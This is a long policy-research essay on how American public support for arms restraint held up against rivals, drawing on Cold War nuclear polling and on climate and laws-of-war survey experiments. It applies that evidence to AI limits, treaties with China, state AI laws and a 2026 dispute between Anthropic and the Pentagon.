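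The wording of the polls may be another reason the answers changed. In March 1960, just before the question about the moratorium, interviewers asked Minnesotans to name the advantages and disadvantages of testing, and fallout was the disadvantage they mentioned most. In January 1961, interviewers reminded Minnesotans that the US had stopped testing in the hope of a treaty and that "no treaty has yet been signed", then asked whether the US should resume "in view of that". People who supported the moratorium as a step towards a treaty had less reason to support it once a pollster told them that no treaty had followed.

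The Soviet breach removed most of the remaining opposition to testing in general, but it did not immediately persuade the public to support atmospheric tests like the Soviet ones. In November 1961, after the Soviet series, Gallup found that more Americans opposed than supported resuming tests in the atmosphere. Supporters outnumbered opponents by January, and by March they made up at least 60% of the public. The Iowa polls, which used identical wording, also found support growing over the winter. Several months of argument, with American underground tests already under way, may have done as much to build that support as the breach itself.

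Eighteen months later, Americans supported a treaty to end the tests they had wanted to resume. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that more than seven in ten were in favour. The poll was published on 8 July 1963, a week before negotiations opened in Moscow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In Iowa, 61% had wanted atmospheric tests in April 1962, and 69% favoured the treaty in October 1963. Unless many Iowans had changed their minds, at least 30% held both views. The two views are consistent if one thinks that either both countries should test or neither should.

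Trust in the Soviet Union didn't produce this support. In November 1963, 73% of Americans told Harris that the Soviet signature did not mean Russia had become more peaceful. Graham finds little evidence that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to war, changed people's preferences on testing or a ban. Distrust did matter to the treaty's opponents. Among the 17% in Gallup's August poll who wanted the Senate to reject it, 60% said they didn't trust the Russians.

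Support for the treaty was also less widespread than the headline figures suggest, because many people had no opinion. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) reports that about 13% of both men and women opposed it, but 47% of women and 22% of men had no opinion or had not heard of it. So at most 40% of women favoured it outright. The treaty faced little resistance partly because many people weren't following the issue. It also allowed underground testing to continue, so voters did not have to choose between restraint and an American weapons programme.

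### Sputnik and the missile gap

In October 1957, between the NORC polls and the moratorium, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a warhead to the US. Over the next three years, politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have many more long-range missiles than the US. The US turned out to be ahead.

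Graham describes support for nuclear testing as stable from the 1956 election into 1958. It should have jumped if a visible Soviet success had turned people against restraint. In May 1958, seven months after Sputnik, 62% of Minnesotans wanted the government to carry out its planned hydrogen bomb tests and 24% wanted to cancel them. The question mentioned a Soviet proposal for a general halt, which probably made some respondents more willing to cancel, so the results don't reflect only the reaction to Sputnik. Support for a mutual test ban also didn't collapse.

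The alarm also did not produce a majority for higher military spending. In early 1960, at the height of the missile-gap debate, Gallup asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or the right amount on defence. Only about one in five said too little, though this single poll can't show whether that share had risen since Sputnik.

In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of weakness on defence and also supported a comprehensive test ban. The polls on testing suggest that this combination matched public opinion well, because many voters wanted both toughness and restraint.

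### SALT II lost ground before Afghanistan

Relations with Moscow improved in the early 1970s, which Smith's *The Polls* describes as a period of détente, and then worsened. In June 1979, President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It would have limited each country to 2,250 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers until 1985. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 the White House announced that Carter had asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty (Southerland, *Delay on SALT*, 1980).

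Gallup's polls show that the invasion did not turn the public against the treaty, although the timing suggests it did. Five times, Gallup asked people who knew of the treaty whether they wanted the Senate to ratify it. The last two columns give their answers as shares of all adults.

| Date | Had heard of SALT II | Ratify, among those who had heard | Don't ratify, among those who had heard | Ratify, among all adults | Don't ratify, among all adults |
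|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1979 | 59% | 51% | 18% | 30% | 11% |
| June 1979 | 82% | 48% | 26% | 39% | 21% |
| October 1979 | 81% | 34% | 35% | 28% | 28% |
| March 1980 | 77% | 39% | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| October 1980 | 77% | 39% | 32% | 30% | 25% |

Among people who had heard of the SALT II treaty, support for it fell by 17 points between March and October 1979, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In March 1980, three months after the invasion, support was slightly higher than in October.

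After the conversion, the share of all adults who wanted ratification was about the same in October 1979 as in March, while the share against it more than doubled. Opposition also grew more than support in polls by NBC and the Associated Press, which let people say that they had not heard enough to judge. Between March and October, support in those polls rose from 13% to 25% and opposition from 6% to 26%. The treaty lost some supporters after it was signed in June, but its main problem over the whole period was that most people who formed a new opinion opposed it.

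More Americans supported arms control in general than supported SALT II. Graham finds that about 70% favoured an arms agreement with the Soviet Union throughout the debate, even in NBC surveys where support for SALT II was much lower. Carter's pollster, Pat Caddell, took the general support as a sign that the public would back the treaty. State Department analysts correctly warned that support for an agreement in general was different from support for SALT II. A poll about "an AI treaty with China" could mislead a government in the same way.

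Many Americans supported an arms agreement even though they expected the Soviets to cheat. In a May 1979 Harris poll, 76% favoured a new SALT agreement, and 72% agreed that the Russians would probably find a way to cheat on it. At least 48% must have held both views (76 + 72 − 100). Some may have thought that an imperfect limit was better than none, or that the US would catch any serious violation.

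Outright rejection of nuclear arms agreements rose only slightly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harris asked people whether the US should refuse to sign any agreement limiting nuclear weapons because it would keep its side of the bargain and the Russians would not. The share who said yes rose from 42% in May 1979 to 47% in November 1980.

Other Soviet actions, and fears about the balance of power, seem to have hurt the treaty more. In the autumn of 1979, reports of Soviet combat troops in Cuba caused a political row. In October, 63% told Harris pollsters that the Senate should refuse to ratify the treaty unless the troops left, and 53% agreed with the treaty's opponents that it would give Russia nuclear superiority by the mid-1980s. Even allowing for the agree-or-disagree format, the second result suggests that many people had come to see the treaty as a bad deal as well as a reward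 for Soviet misbehaviour.

In March 1979, the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against SALT II, commissioned a poll that focused on the treaty's terms. It asked people to choose among several descriptions of their view. Only 20% chose one of the two that supported the treaty, 42% wanted "more protection for the United States" before they would support it, 9% strongly opposed it and 30% did not know enough. That same month, Gallup found nearly three supporters for every opponent among people who had heard of the treaty. Both polls could be right, because many people who favoured ratification might have preferred better terms.

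Graham doubts that the committee changed many minds, since opinion on defence had been turning more hawkish before it began its work. He puts its effect at no more than 10 points and blames the Carter administration for a campaign full of technical detail. For example, officials did little to emphasise that the Soviet Union would have to destroy several hundred missiles while the US would destroy none. Graham worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency during those years, so he is partly criticising his own side. His criticism is plausible, but nobody tested a simpler message at the time.

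After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Americans saw delaying the SALT II treaty as a way to punish it. In a Harris poll in January 1980, 71% favoured asking the Senate to postpone ratification, although only 12% thought this would be very effective in discouraging further invasions. Even before the invasion, informal counts of uncommitted senators had suggested that the treaty might not get the two-thirds majority it needed. The invasion ended its chances by changing what Carter and the Senate were willing to do, while public opinion changed much less.

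### The freeze and the fear of falling behind

In the early 1980s, a popular movement called for the US and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals at existing levels. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many localities had passed resolutions for an immediate end to the arms race. A freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, and in November 1982 the movement won votes in eight states.

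The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports that in a New York Times/CBS poll that spring, 72% supported a freeze at present levels, but only 30% would support one that allowed the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength. This 42-point drop is much larger than the changes in support for SALT II, and larger than the 14- to 15-point rises in support for AI weapons when Brookings and Gallup mentioned other countries' programmes.

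The condition in the question concerned the two countries' relative strength after both had stopped, not a rival who refused to stop. Many supporters therefore wanted a roughly equal result as well as reciprocity. This mattered politically because the Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union was already ahead, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that a freeze would invite a nuclear attack. Anyone who believed these claims had reason to answer the plain question as if it included the condition.

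Some of the drop may come from asking people to reconsider, as with other conditional questions. The condition also presented people with a clear loss and gave them no reason to accept it. If the pollsters had added that the Soviet advantage would be too small to matter in a war, more than 30% would probably have kept supporting the freeze.

By the same reasoning, support for an AI freeze depends on who people think is ahead. An American who thinks the US leads can see a mutual halt as a way to keep the lead, while one who thinks China leads may see it as accepting defeat. Pew and Public First found opposite answers in the same month about which country people think leads, so a poll on a mutual pause could give quite different results depending on whether it first told respondents who was ahead.

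Opinion moved towards arms again after the freeze movement's election victories. TIME reported a Yankelovich poll in which 59% thought the US had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself, down from 71% in October. The share who saw the freeze campaign as a genuine grass-roots movement fell to 32%, from 38% in June. Some people may have believed the charge that foreign Communists had duped its leaders. Yankelovich didn't ask about the freeze under different conditions, so the poll can't show whether fear of Soviet strength had grown.

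### Military spending as a thermostat

These polls show what people wanted at particular moments. Political scientists have used longer series on military spending to estimate how opinion responds to a rival and how governments respond to opinion.

Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) starts from the fact that most spending polls ask whether the government should spend more or less, not how much it should spend in total. The answer depends on both the level people want, *P*\*, and the actual level, *P*. The preference for more spending, *R*, is the difference between them, *R* = *P*\* − *P*. When spending rises and the ideal level stays the same, *R* falls, much as a heater switches off once a room is warm enough.

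No poll measures the ideal level directly, so Wlezien uses other variables to stand in for it. For defence, one of them is net dislike of the Soviet Union, the percentage who dislike it minus the percentage who like it. The equation then has roughly this form:

*R* = *a* + *b* × (net dislike) − *c* × (defence spending)

Wlezien found that Americans wanted more defence spending when they disliked the Soviet Union more, and a smaller increase after spending had gone up.

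Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 10-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union raises net support for higher defence spending by 4 points, and each $10 billion added to the defence budget lowers it by 3 points. A Soviet invasion raises net dislike by 20 points, so support rises by 8. Congress then adds $20 billion, and support falls by 6. Polls taken before the invasion and after the budget increase would differ by only 2 points, even though people now want a much larger military.

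The share of Americans who said the country spent too little on defence roughly halved between 1980 and 1982, as the budget grew under Reagan. Many had apparently got the increase they wanted rather than warmed to the Soviet Union, which 73% still rated unfavourably in March 1983.

The model provides another possible reason why net support for AI weapons was the same in the Brookings and Gallup polls, seven years apart. Fear of rivals may have raised the amount of military AI people wanted while the armed forces were acquiring more of it. This explanation fits the polls imperfectly, because they asked whether the US should develop the technology at all, not whether it should develop more.

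In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (1991), Larry Bartels compared House members' votes on defence at the start of the Reagan build-up with opinion in their districts in 1980. After allowing for other political influences, he estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion to the Pentagon's 1982 budget, nearly a tenth of the total.

Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett's *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (1992) examined changes in American military spending from 1965 to 1990. Changes in public opinion helped predict changes in spending, even after accounting for Soviet spending and the US budget deficit. Opinion mattered more than the deficit but less than Soviet military spending or the gap between the two countries. Hartley and Russett found no evidence that the government was systematically manipulating opinion to justify its budgets.

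Together, these studies support part of the argument that rivalry erodes restraint. Hostility to a rival increased demand for arms, and Congress funded more of them. But the polls on testing show that people could want more military spending without rejecting a treaty. Hartley and Russett's results also imply that governments reacted directly to Soviet spending, so American restraint could have weakened even if the public had stayed calm.

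### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles and launchers with satellites, and neither could hide a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. When the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961, there was no need to argue about whether a breach had occurred. A government can count AI chips and locate large data centres, but it can't easily see what a rival is training there or how good its methods are. A breach of an AI agreement might stay secret for months, or one side might allege a breach that had not happened.

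People relied on others to judge Soviet compliance, and those judgments could affect public support for restraint. In October 1979, 70% told Harris that the Senate should ratify SALT II if military leaders said the US could adequately monitor a Soviet build-up. Military leaders would find it harder to give that assurance about AI. The missile gap shows that a false belief about a rival can last for years even when the weapons are large enough to photograph.

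Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in its civilian use, though the difference is easy to overstate. Many Americans thought that bomb tests had peaceful benefits. In July 1957, 60% accepted the argument that testing had to continue if the country was to develop nuclear power. But a test ban took nothing away from consumers. Limits on frontier AI could delay products that people want, which might make voters less patient with the limits.

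Private ownership further weakens the comparison with military spending. Presidents could stop nuclear tests by order, and Congress set the defence budget each year, so voters could react to a visible policy. AI companies decide much of the pace of AI development. If the public responds to that pace as it did to defence budgets, faster progress would make more people want to slow down, even while fear of China pushed the other way. Pollsters would then see concern about AI rise during a race and could easily conclude that the rivalry had no effect.

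## Which forms of restraint keep their support under rivalry?

In 1955, only 15% of Americans wanted the United States to stop hydrogen bomb tests on its own, but about 65% would have accepted a ban that also bound the Soviet Union. Evidently, whether a public that fears a rival supports a limit can depend on the limit's terms. Researchers have tested the effect of few such terms for AI, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on climate policy and the laws of war.

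### Safety, authority and allies

The most detailed test for AI is the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The experiment randomly varied whether the proposals aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

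People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each. These gaps understate people's preferences. In about 43% of the pairs, for example, both proposals had the same aim, so respondents couldn't choose between safety and innovation. In the other 57%, the implied gap is about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), which means people picked safety about 60% of the time.

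That is still well below the 80% who chose caution in the Fox News polls. Respondents had two other features to weigh, and the researchers kept people who failed an attention check, whose careless answers pull every result towards 50%. Both proposals in each pair were regulations, so choosing innovation didn't mean rejecting rules.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US. In China it was weak enough to be due to chance. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are thinking of their country's competitive position. If so, the publics of the two supposed rivals are the least keen on rules that would bind both. But the proposals did not specify which countries would join or whether anyone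 would check compliance. An American who distrusts the UN could reject rules "at the international level" and still want an agreement with China that includes inspections.

Across the seven countries combined, people favoured international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace or policing. They preferred safety about as strongly for warfare as for the other two, although they had just read that AI could bring a battlefield advantage. They had not read that a rival was pursuing that advantage.

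Americans seem more comfortable working with allies than with international rules in general. Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's 2025 survey, 42% wanted the US to advance its AI technology with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a small group of its closest allies, and 14% alone. Democrats chose the broad group more often than Republicans (58% against 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the US to work alone.

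Gallup asked about developing AI, not limiting it, and China is not an ally, so the result doesn't show that Americans want restraint to depend on what a rival does. A limit shared with allies might still be easier to defend than one the US adopts alone. *AI on the Battlefield?* found that news of allies' weapons programmes raised support for autonomous weapons, and there would be no such news if those allies had accepted the same limit.

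### Following a good example but not a bad one

Climate policy poses a similar problem, because a country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts while every other country shares the benefit. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked whether people want their own country's efforts to depend on those of others. In a 2009 survey of the US and 12 European countries, an average of 79% wanted their country to do as much as possible even if others did less, and 21% wanted it to do no more than other countries did. In the US, the figures were 76% and 24%.

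Tingley and Tomz asked 708 Americans what the US should do if most other countries used much more fossil fuel, a little more, the same amount, a little less or much less. They scored each answer from −100, for a large increase in American use, to +100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use the same. It rose to 64 when others made small cuts and to over 70 when they made large ones, but it did not fall when others used more. A few people wanted the US to do less to cut its use in response, but about as many wanted it to cut more to compensate.

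People preferred to punish a country that broke its promise rather than copy it. All respondents read about a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more, but half read that it had made the promise in a treaty. Only 2–3% of either group thought the US should respond by using more fossil fuel itself. But 37% wanted to cut off trade with the country if it had broken an ordinary promise, and 51% if it had broken a treaty. The treaty also raised support for criticising the country publicly, from 48% to 59%.

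Tingley and Tomz call copying the other country's behaviour "intrinsic reciprocity" and punishing it by other means "extrinsic reciprocity". Their evidence is better for extrinsic reciprocity. Each respondent answered all five questions about fossil fuel, so some may have hidden a willingness to copy in order to look consistent. The treaty comparison avoids that problem because it used randomly chosen groups. The respondents were volunteers from an online work site, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about two to one, but Republicans didn't want to burn more fossil fuel in response to others either.

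### Six points for company

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, dispute the idea that other countries' behaviour hardly matters to public support. In April 2019 they asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of a carbon tax. A random half read that their own country would introduce it alone, and the other half read that other major economies would introduce it too. Among those who read nothing about how well the tax would work, 53% approved of acting alone and 59% of acting together.

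Other respondents also read how much experts expected the tax to help. When experts expected it to prevent most of the damage from climate change, 57% approved of acting alone and 62% approved of acting with other countries. When they expected it to prevent only a little, approval was almost the same either way. People may therefore value other countries' participation partly because it makes a policy more likely to succeed, although that doesn't explain why participation still raised approval when success already seemed likely. Only about 1,000 people read each of the six versions, too few to measure differences between the effects precisely.

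The two research teams disagree less than they appear to. Assuming nobody approved of only the unilateral tax, about nine in ten people who approved of the joint tax would also have approved of the unilateral one (53 ÷ 59). Among the Americans in the fossil fuel study, 55% gave the same answer whatever other countries did and 23% consistently followed them. Both results suggest that only a minority's support depends on what other countries do. But that minority can matter politically. Bechtel and colleagues found a clear majority for the joint tax but could not be confident that the unilateral tax had one.

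### The price of a treaty

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), an earlier conjoint experiment, shows which other terms matter. In it, 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the US chose between climate agreements that varied in what they cost households, how countries shared the cost, how many countries joined, who monitored compliance and what happened to a country that missed its target.

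| Change to the agreement | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| 80 countries join instead of 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries join instead of 20 | +15 points |
| It costs 1% of national income instead of 0.5% | −10 points |
| It costs 2% of national income instead of 0.5% | About −25 points |
| A medium penalty for missing targets instead of none | −2 points |
| A high penalty instead of none | −5 points |

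Cost mattered most. Even near-universal participation would not make up for the support lost if the cost rose from 0.5% to 2% of national income. For an average American household, 1% came to $107 a month. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, a 2021 experiment on a global vaccination agreement, also found that cost had the largest effect, with support 18 points lower at $20 per household than at $1. Surveys on AI treaties have not told respondents what the treaties would cost, so they probably overstate support for any treaty that would noticeably delay useful products or slow economic growth.

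A higher cost doesn't seem to make people care more about whether many other countries join an agreement. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the data from the climate conjoint and found that people preferred agreements with many members by about the same margin whatever the agreement cost them.

People had at least two reasons for wanting more countries to join. Before the experiment, Bechtel and Scheve had respondents play a game in which they could share a gift card with another player. Those who gave more when the other player gave more were nearly twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement, which suggests they cared about fairness. When 160 countries joined instead of 20, support also rose by 20 points among people who strongly supported climate co-operation and 9 points among those who didn't, presumably because strong supporters cared whether the agreement would work.

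Monitoring by an independent commission made an agreement more popular than letting each government monitor itself. But among people who were lukewarm about climate co-operation, support fell if the United Nations or Greenpeace did the monitoring. An AI treaty might have the same problem, since the hawks it needs to win over could distrust international inspectors. Americans do like independent checks on AI at home. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to.

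A low penalty for missing targets made agreements slightly more popular overall, but not in Britain or the US. High penalties reduced support everywhere. A narrow majority would still cut off trade with a treaty-breaker, but that question was about punishing a foreign country, whereas a penalty written into an agreement could fall on the respondent's own household.

### When the enemy breaks the rules first

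Unlike emissions cuts, restraint in war can benefit an enemy. The Geneva Conventions require armies to protect prisoners "in all circumstances", but fighters still expect restraint to be mutual, according to the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025).

In *A Clash of Norms*, Chu (2019) found through survey experiments that Americans' views on how the US should treat prisoners of war depended on how the enemy behaved. The effect was largest among people who believed that the US had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely. Many of them seem to see the law as a bargain that the enemy can break. In the dissertation *Essays on liberal norms, public opinion, and the law of war*, Chu (2018) concludes that knowing the law can make people more willing to endorse violations in response to the enemy's.

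Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found weaker evidence that democracies obey the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same. In its scenario, which appears in *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, a US president is bombing rebels in an allied country when the rebels take shelter in civilians' homes. Chilton describes the results as only qualified support for the view.

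Chu attributes the absence of this effect in earlier studies of prisoners to their design. They compared people who had read about the enemy's conduct with people who had read nothing, without controlling what the second group assumed. If most of that group already assumed that the enemy abused prisoners, news of abuse would change little, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that reciprocity didn't matter. A better design is to tell one group that the enemy keeps the rule and another that it doesn't.

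In *AI on the Battlefield?*, existing beliefs about China could similarly have hidden any effect that news of foreign weapons programmes had on support for global co-operation, although the news did raise support for the weapons.

People may copy an enemy's abuses but not a polluter's emissions because mistreating prisoners hurts the enemy, while burning more coal pollutes their own air. By this reasoning, dropping domestic AI safety rules because China has none would be more like burning coal, and building autonomous weapons because China has them would be more like retaliation. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but none tested it directly.

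### Four designs compared

A government that wants to limit AI under rivalry has roughly four options. It can ban something regardless of what others do, make a pledge that lapses if others don't join, negotiate a treaty with inspections, or adopt safety rules for its own market. No survey has measured support for all four options among the same people, so the table lists the closest evidence for each.

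| Design | Closest evidence on support | If the rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional unilateral ban | 15% would have stopped hydrogen bomb tests alone in 1955; 53% of Europeans backed a carbon tax alone | The ban stays in force, but people who wanted reciprocity may turn against it |
| Pledge that lapses if others do not join | 59% of Europeans backed the tax if other major economies had it too | The limit ends under its own terms |
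| Verified treaty | 74% of Americans backed a treaty on autonomous weapons | The treaty never takes effect, or inspectors report a breach |
| Domestic safety rules | 80% of Americans would keep them if AI developed more slowly; 43% to 33% saw light regulation as a bigger risk than a Chinese lead | The rules stay in force and still protect people at home |

Support for domestic safety rules looks the most secure, since no poll has found more opposition than support, even when pollsters described regulation as the cause of a Chinese lead. But these rules may be popular partly because they restrain little, and support might fall if they delayed the most powerful models by a year.

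A verified treaty does about as well in polls and would restrain AI more. It gives hawks a reason to accept limits, since the rival must accept them too. The Maryland respondents backed one after reading the case against it. But a treaty needs the rival's consent, and the climate experiments suggest that support would also depend on its cost and on who inspects.

The evidence on unilateral bans is the most divided, because the carbon tax had more than three times the support of a unilateral halt to nuclear tests. The questions and periods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with people accepting unilateral costs more readily than unilateral exposure to an enemy. If the US kept a ban on autonomous weapons while China built them, the ban would probably get less support than the carbon tax did.

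### The cost of an escape clause

A pledge that lapses if the rival doesn't join seems to keep supporters whom a unilateral ban would lose. Suppose that 45 voters in 100 want a limit whatever the rival does, 25 want it only if the rival accepts it too, and 30 oppose it. A unilateral ban would get 45 votes. The pledge could get 70 if the firmest supporters don't reject it as too weak.

If the rival then refuses, the clause that won 25 votes at the start makes the pledge lapse, and the limit ends even though 45 voters still want it. Supporters would have to win a vote to restore it. Under an unconditional ban, the limit would stay unless opponents won a vote to repeal it, and they might fail because legislatures are slow and some voters dislike reversals.

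The clause may also change how people think about the limit. If Chu is right that people who see a rule as a mutual commitment are more willing to break it when the other side does, leaders who present restraint as a bargain may be teaching voters to abandon it once a rival does. Leaders who present restraint as right or prudent in itself might win fewer supporters at first but keep more of them. The experiments on prisoners make this plausible but don't prove it, because Chu compared people who already held different beliefs about the law.

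Conditional pledges may also do less to persuade people in other countries. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges by a government raised public support for ambitious climate policy abroad. An American offer to slow AI "if China does" might therefore have little effect on the opinions of Chinese citizens, which may not decide what their government does anyway.

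Defenders of escape clauses can answer that the alternative is often no limit at all. In the 1982 freeze polls, most supporters of a freeze opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union ahead, and a government that ignored such voters might never get its ban adopted. The threat of lapse is also supposed to give the rival a reason to join. Tingley and Tomz doubt that this threat works for climate policy, because the public doesn't want to carry it out. The threat would be more believable for AI weapons, since many Americans want to build them if others do. But a rival that expects the US to eventually race has less to lose by refusing to join.

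Conditional restraint depends heavily on who decides that the condition has failed. A breach of an AI limit would be hard to prove or rule out, so a government that wanted to abandon the limit could cite a suspected breach. AI companies have written similar clauses into their own safety pledges, and they decide for themselves when those clauses apply.

A narrower clause would reduce the danger. It could require independent inspectors to confirm a breach, suspend the limit for six months instead of ending it, or make trade sanctions the first response. The climate evidence gives some support for sanctions, since far more Americans wanted to punish a treaty-breaker through trade than to copy it. The obvious equivalent for AI would be to restrict the rival's access to advanced chips. We don't know whether voters would accept that as a substitute for racing, and hawks might want both.

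### Missing comparisons for AI

No published experiment on AI appears to have randomly varied whether China keeps, breaks or never joins the same limit. Nor has any compared support for monitoring by independent inspectors, the UN and American intelligence agencies, or tested whether a limit shared only with allies is more popular than a purely American one. How a cost per household would affect support is also unknown, as is whether the public would rather punish a violator or copy it.

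A two-stage survey could test whether the escape clause weakens public commitment to a limit. Researchers would first describe the same limit to everyone, including the clause for a random half, and measure support. A few weeks later, they would tell half of each group that China had kept the limit and the other half that China had broken it, then ask whether the US should continue. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the 6 points in the carbon tax experiment, they would need about 1,100 people in each of the four resulting groups. If the clause raises support at first but those who read it are quicker to give up after a breach, a government would have to choose between higher initial support and more lasting commitment. If people react to the breach the same way with or without the clause, a government could offer it without weakening public commitment, though the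 limit would still lapse under its own terms.

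## Does public support keep safety commitments in place?

Political leaders usually decide whether a limit on AI stays in force, but public opinion can constrain them in at least three ways. Voters can remove politicians who weaken a popular limit. Politicians who fear losing office may leave the limit alone. Officials may also read polls as a guide to what the country will accept, and adjust their own views even when their jobs are safe.

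An election constrains leaders on an issue only if enough voters care about it and can tell the candidates apart on it. Fear of a backlash can constrain leaders even when few voters care yet, because a politician only has to believe that voters might start to care.

### Do polls change officials' minds?

Researchers can test part of this question by telling some officials what the public thinks and comparing their answers with those of officials who weren't told. Allison and colleagues cite three recent survey experiments on how public opinion affects foreign policy. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing data on public opinion changed high-level politicians' views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. Smetana and co-authors (2025) found that public preferences can affect how willing policymakers are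 to support using nuclear weapons.

The result for officers suggests that public opinion can have an effect before a leader decides anything. If generals expect the public to object to an option, they may never recommend it.

It is less clear how much this helps AI safety. An official answering a survey gives up nothing by deferring to the public, but one making a real decision may have to give up money, allies or a military advantage. Officials outside an experiment can also choose which poll to believe. On AI regulation, one official could cite the Fox News polls, in which caution led by a wide margin, while another could cite the RMG Research poll, in which it led by only 10 points.

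Officials who follow public opinion won't always show restraint. In the experiments on force and nuclear weapons, public reluctance gives officials a reason to hold back. But public support for autonomous weapons rises when people hear that other countries are building them, which would give responsive officials a reason to build them too. During the Cold War, Congress responded to public demand by buying more arms.

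### A permissive public

An older view is that the public is permissive about security policy, meaning that most people pay it little attention, have no firm opinion on the details and accept what leaders decide, especially the leaders of their own party. On this view, a poll showing 75% support for a limit mostly records the answers people give when asked, rather than firm opinions.

The Biden administration's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine fits this description fairly well. Allison and colleagues note that Americans prefer conventional strikes to ones with cluster munitions, yet a plurality of Democrats eventually backed the decision, while a majority of Republicans opposed it. Many people seem to have judged the decision by who made it, although disagreement about the war itself could have produced the same split.

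A permissive public also leaves leaders free to adopt limits. The 1963 test ban treaty met little resistance partly because many Americans weren't following the issue. Both views of the public can be right, since people who ignore an issue this year may notice it next year. Experienced politicians know that, but it's hard to predict which issues people will notice.

### Congress and the state AI laws

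Several American states have passed AI laws, and parts of the AI industry want Congress to override them. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. Supporters of a single national standard argue that conflicting state rules slow companies down, and President Trump and others add that this helps China.

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. Congress then defeated the moratorium almost unanimously.

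This is the clearest recent case of lawmakers doing what the public wanted on AI despite pressure to do the opposite, but it doesn't prove that the polls caused their decision. Support of about 70% doesn't usually produce a nearly unanimous vote, so lawmakers probably had other reasons, such as objections from officials in their home states. The polls may have mattered mainly because they made it safe to listen to those objections.

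After the defeat, Trump issued an order against state AI regulation, which Schneier on Security describes as delivering a key industry priority. A December 2025 poll by Navigator Research had found net support of +48 for more AI regulation. Trump could go against public opinion more easily than members of Congress could, because he was in his second term and would not face voters again.

An executive order is weaker than the measure Congress rejected, however. A president can tell federal agencies to challenge state laws or withhold money from states that pass them, but only Congress or the courts can set those laws aside. The state laws survived largely because removing them would have required a new federal law, and most members of Congress didn't want to pass one.

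The difficulty of passing federal laws also works against supporters of restraint. According to Fortune (2026), a slow-moving Congress suits Leading the Future, the largest political fund backed by the AI industry, while a patchwork of state laws suits Anthropic and the groups it supports. When Congress does nothing, companies must still follow state rules but face no strict national ones.

Voters would also have trouble punishing a more modest override. Few want to bar states from regulating AI, but most support the idea of a national standard. A politician could therefore replace stricter state laws with a weak national standard and say that voters had asked for it.

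### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressured Anthropic with threats and ultimatums after the company refused to let the US military use its AI model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reported that by early March the Pentagon had barred use of the model and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to national security.

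ITIF polled 1,976 adults on 25 February, while the Pentagon was still making threats. When asked to choose, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access to ensure national security. Support for the company's position was higher when the questions were more general, as the table shows.

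| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |
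| The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45% | 57% | 29% |
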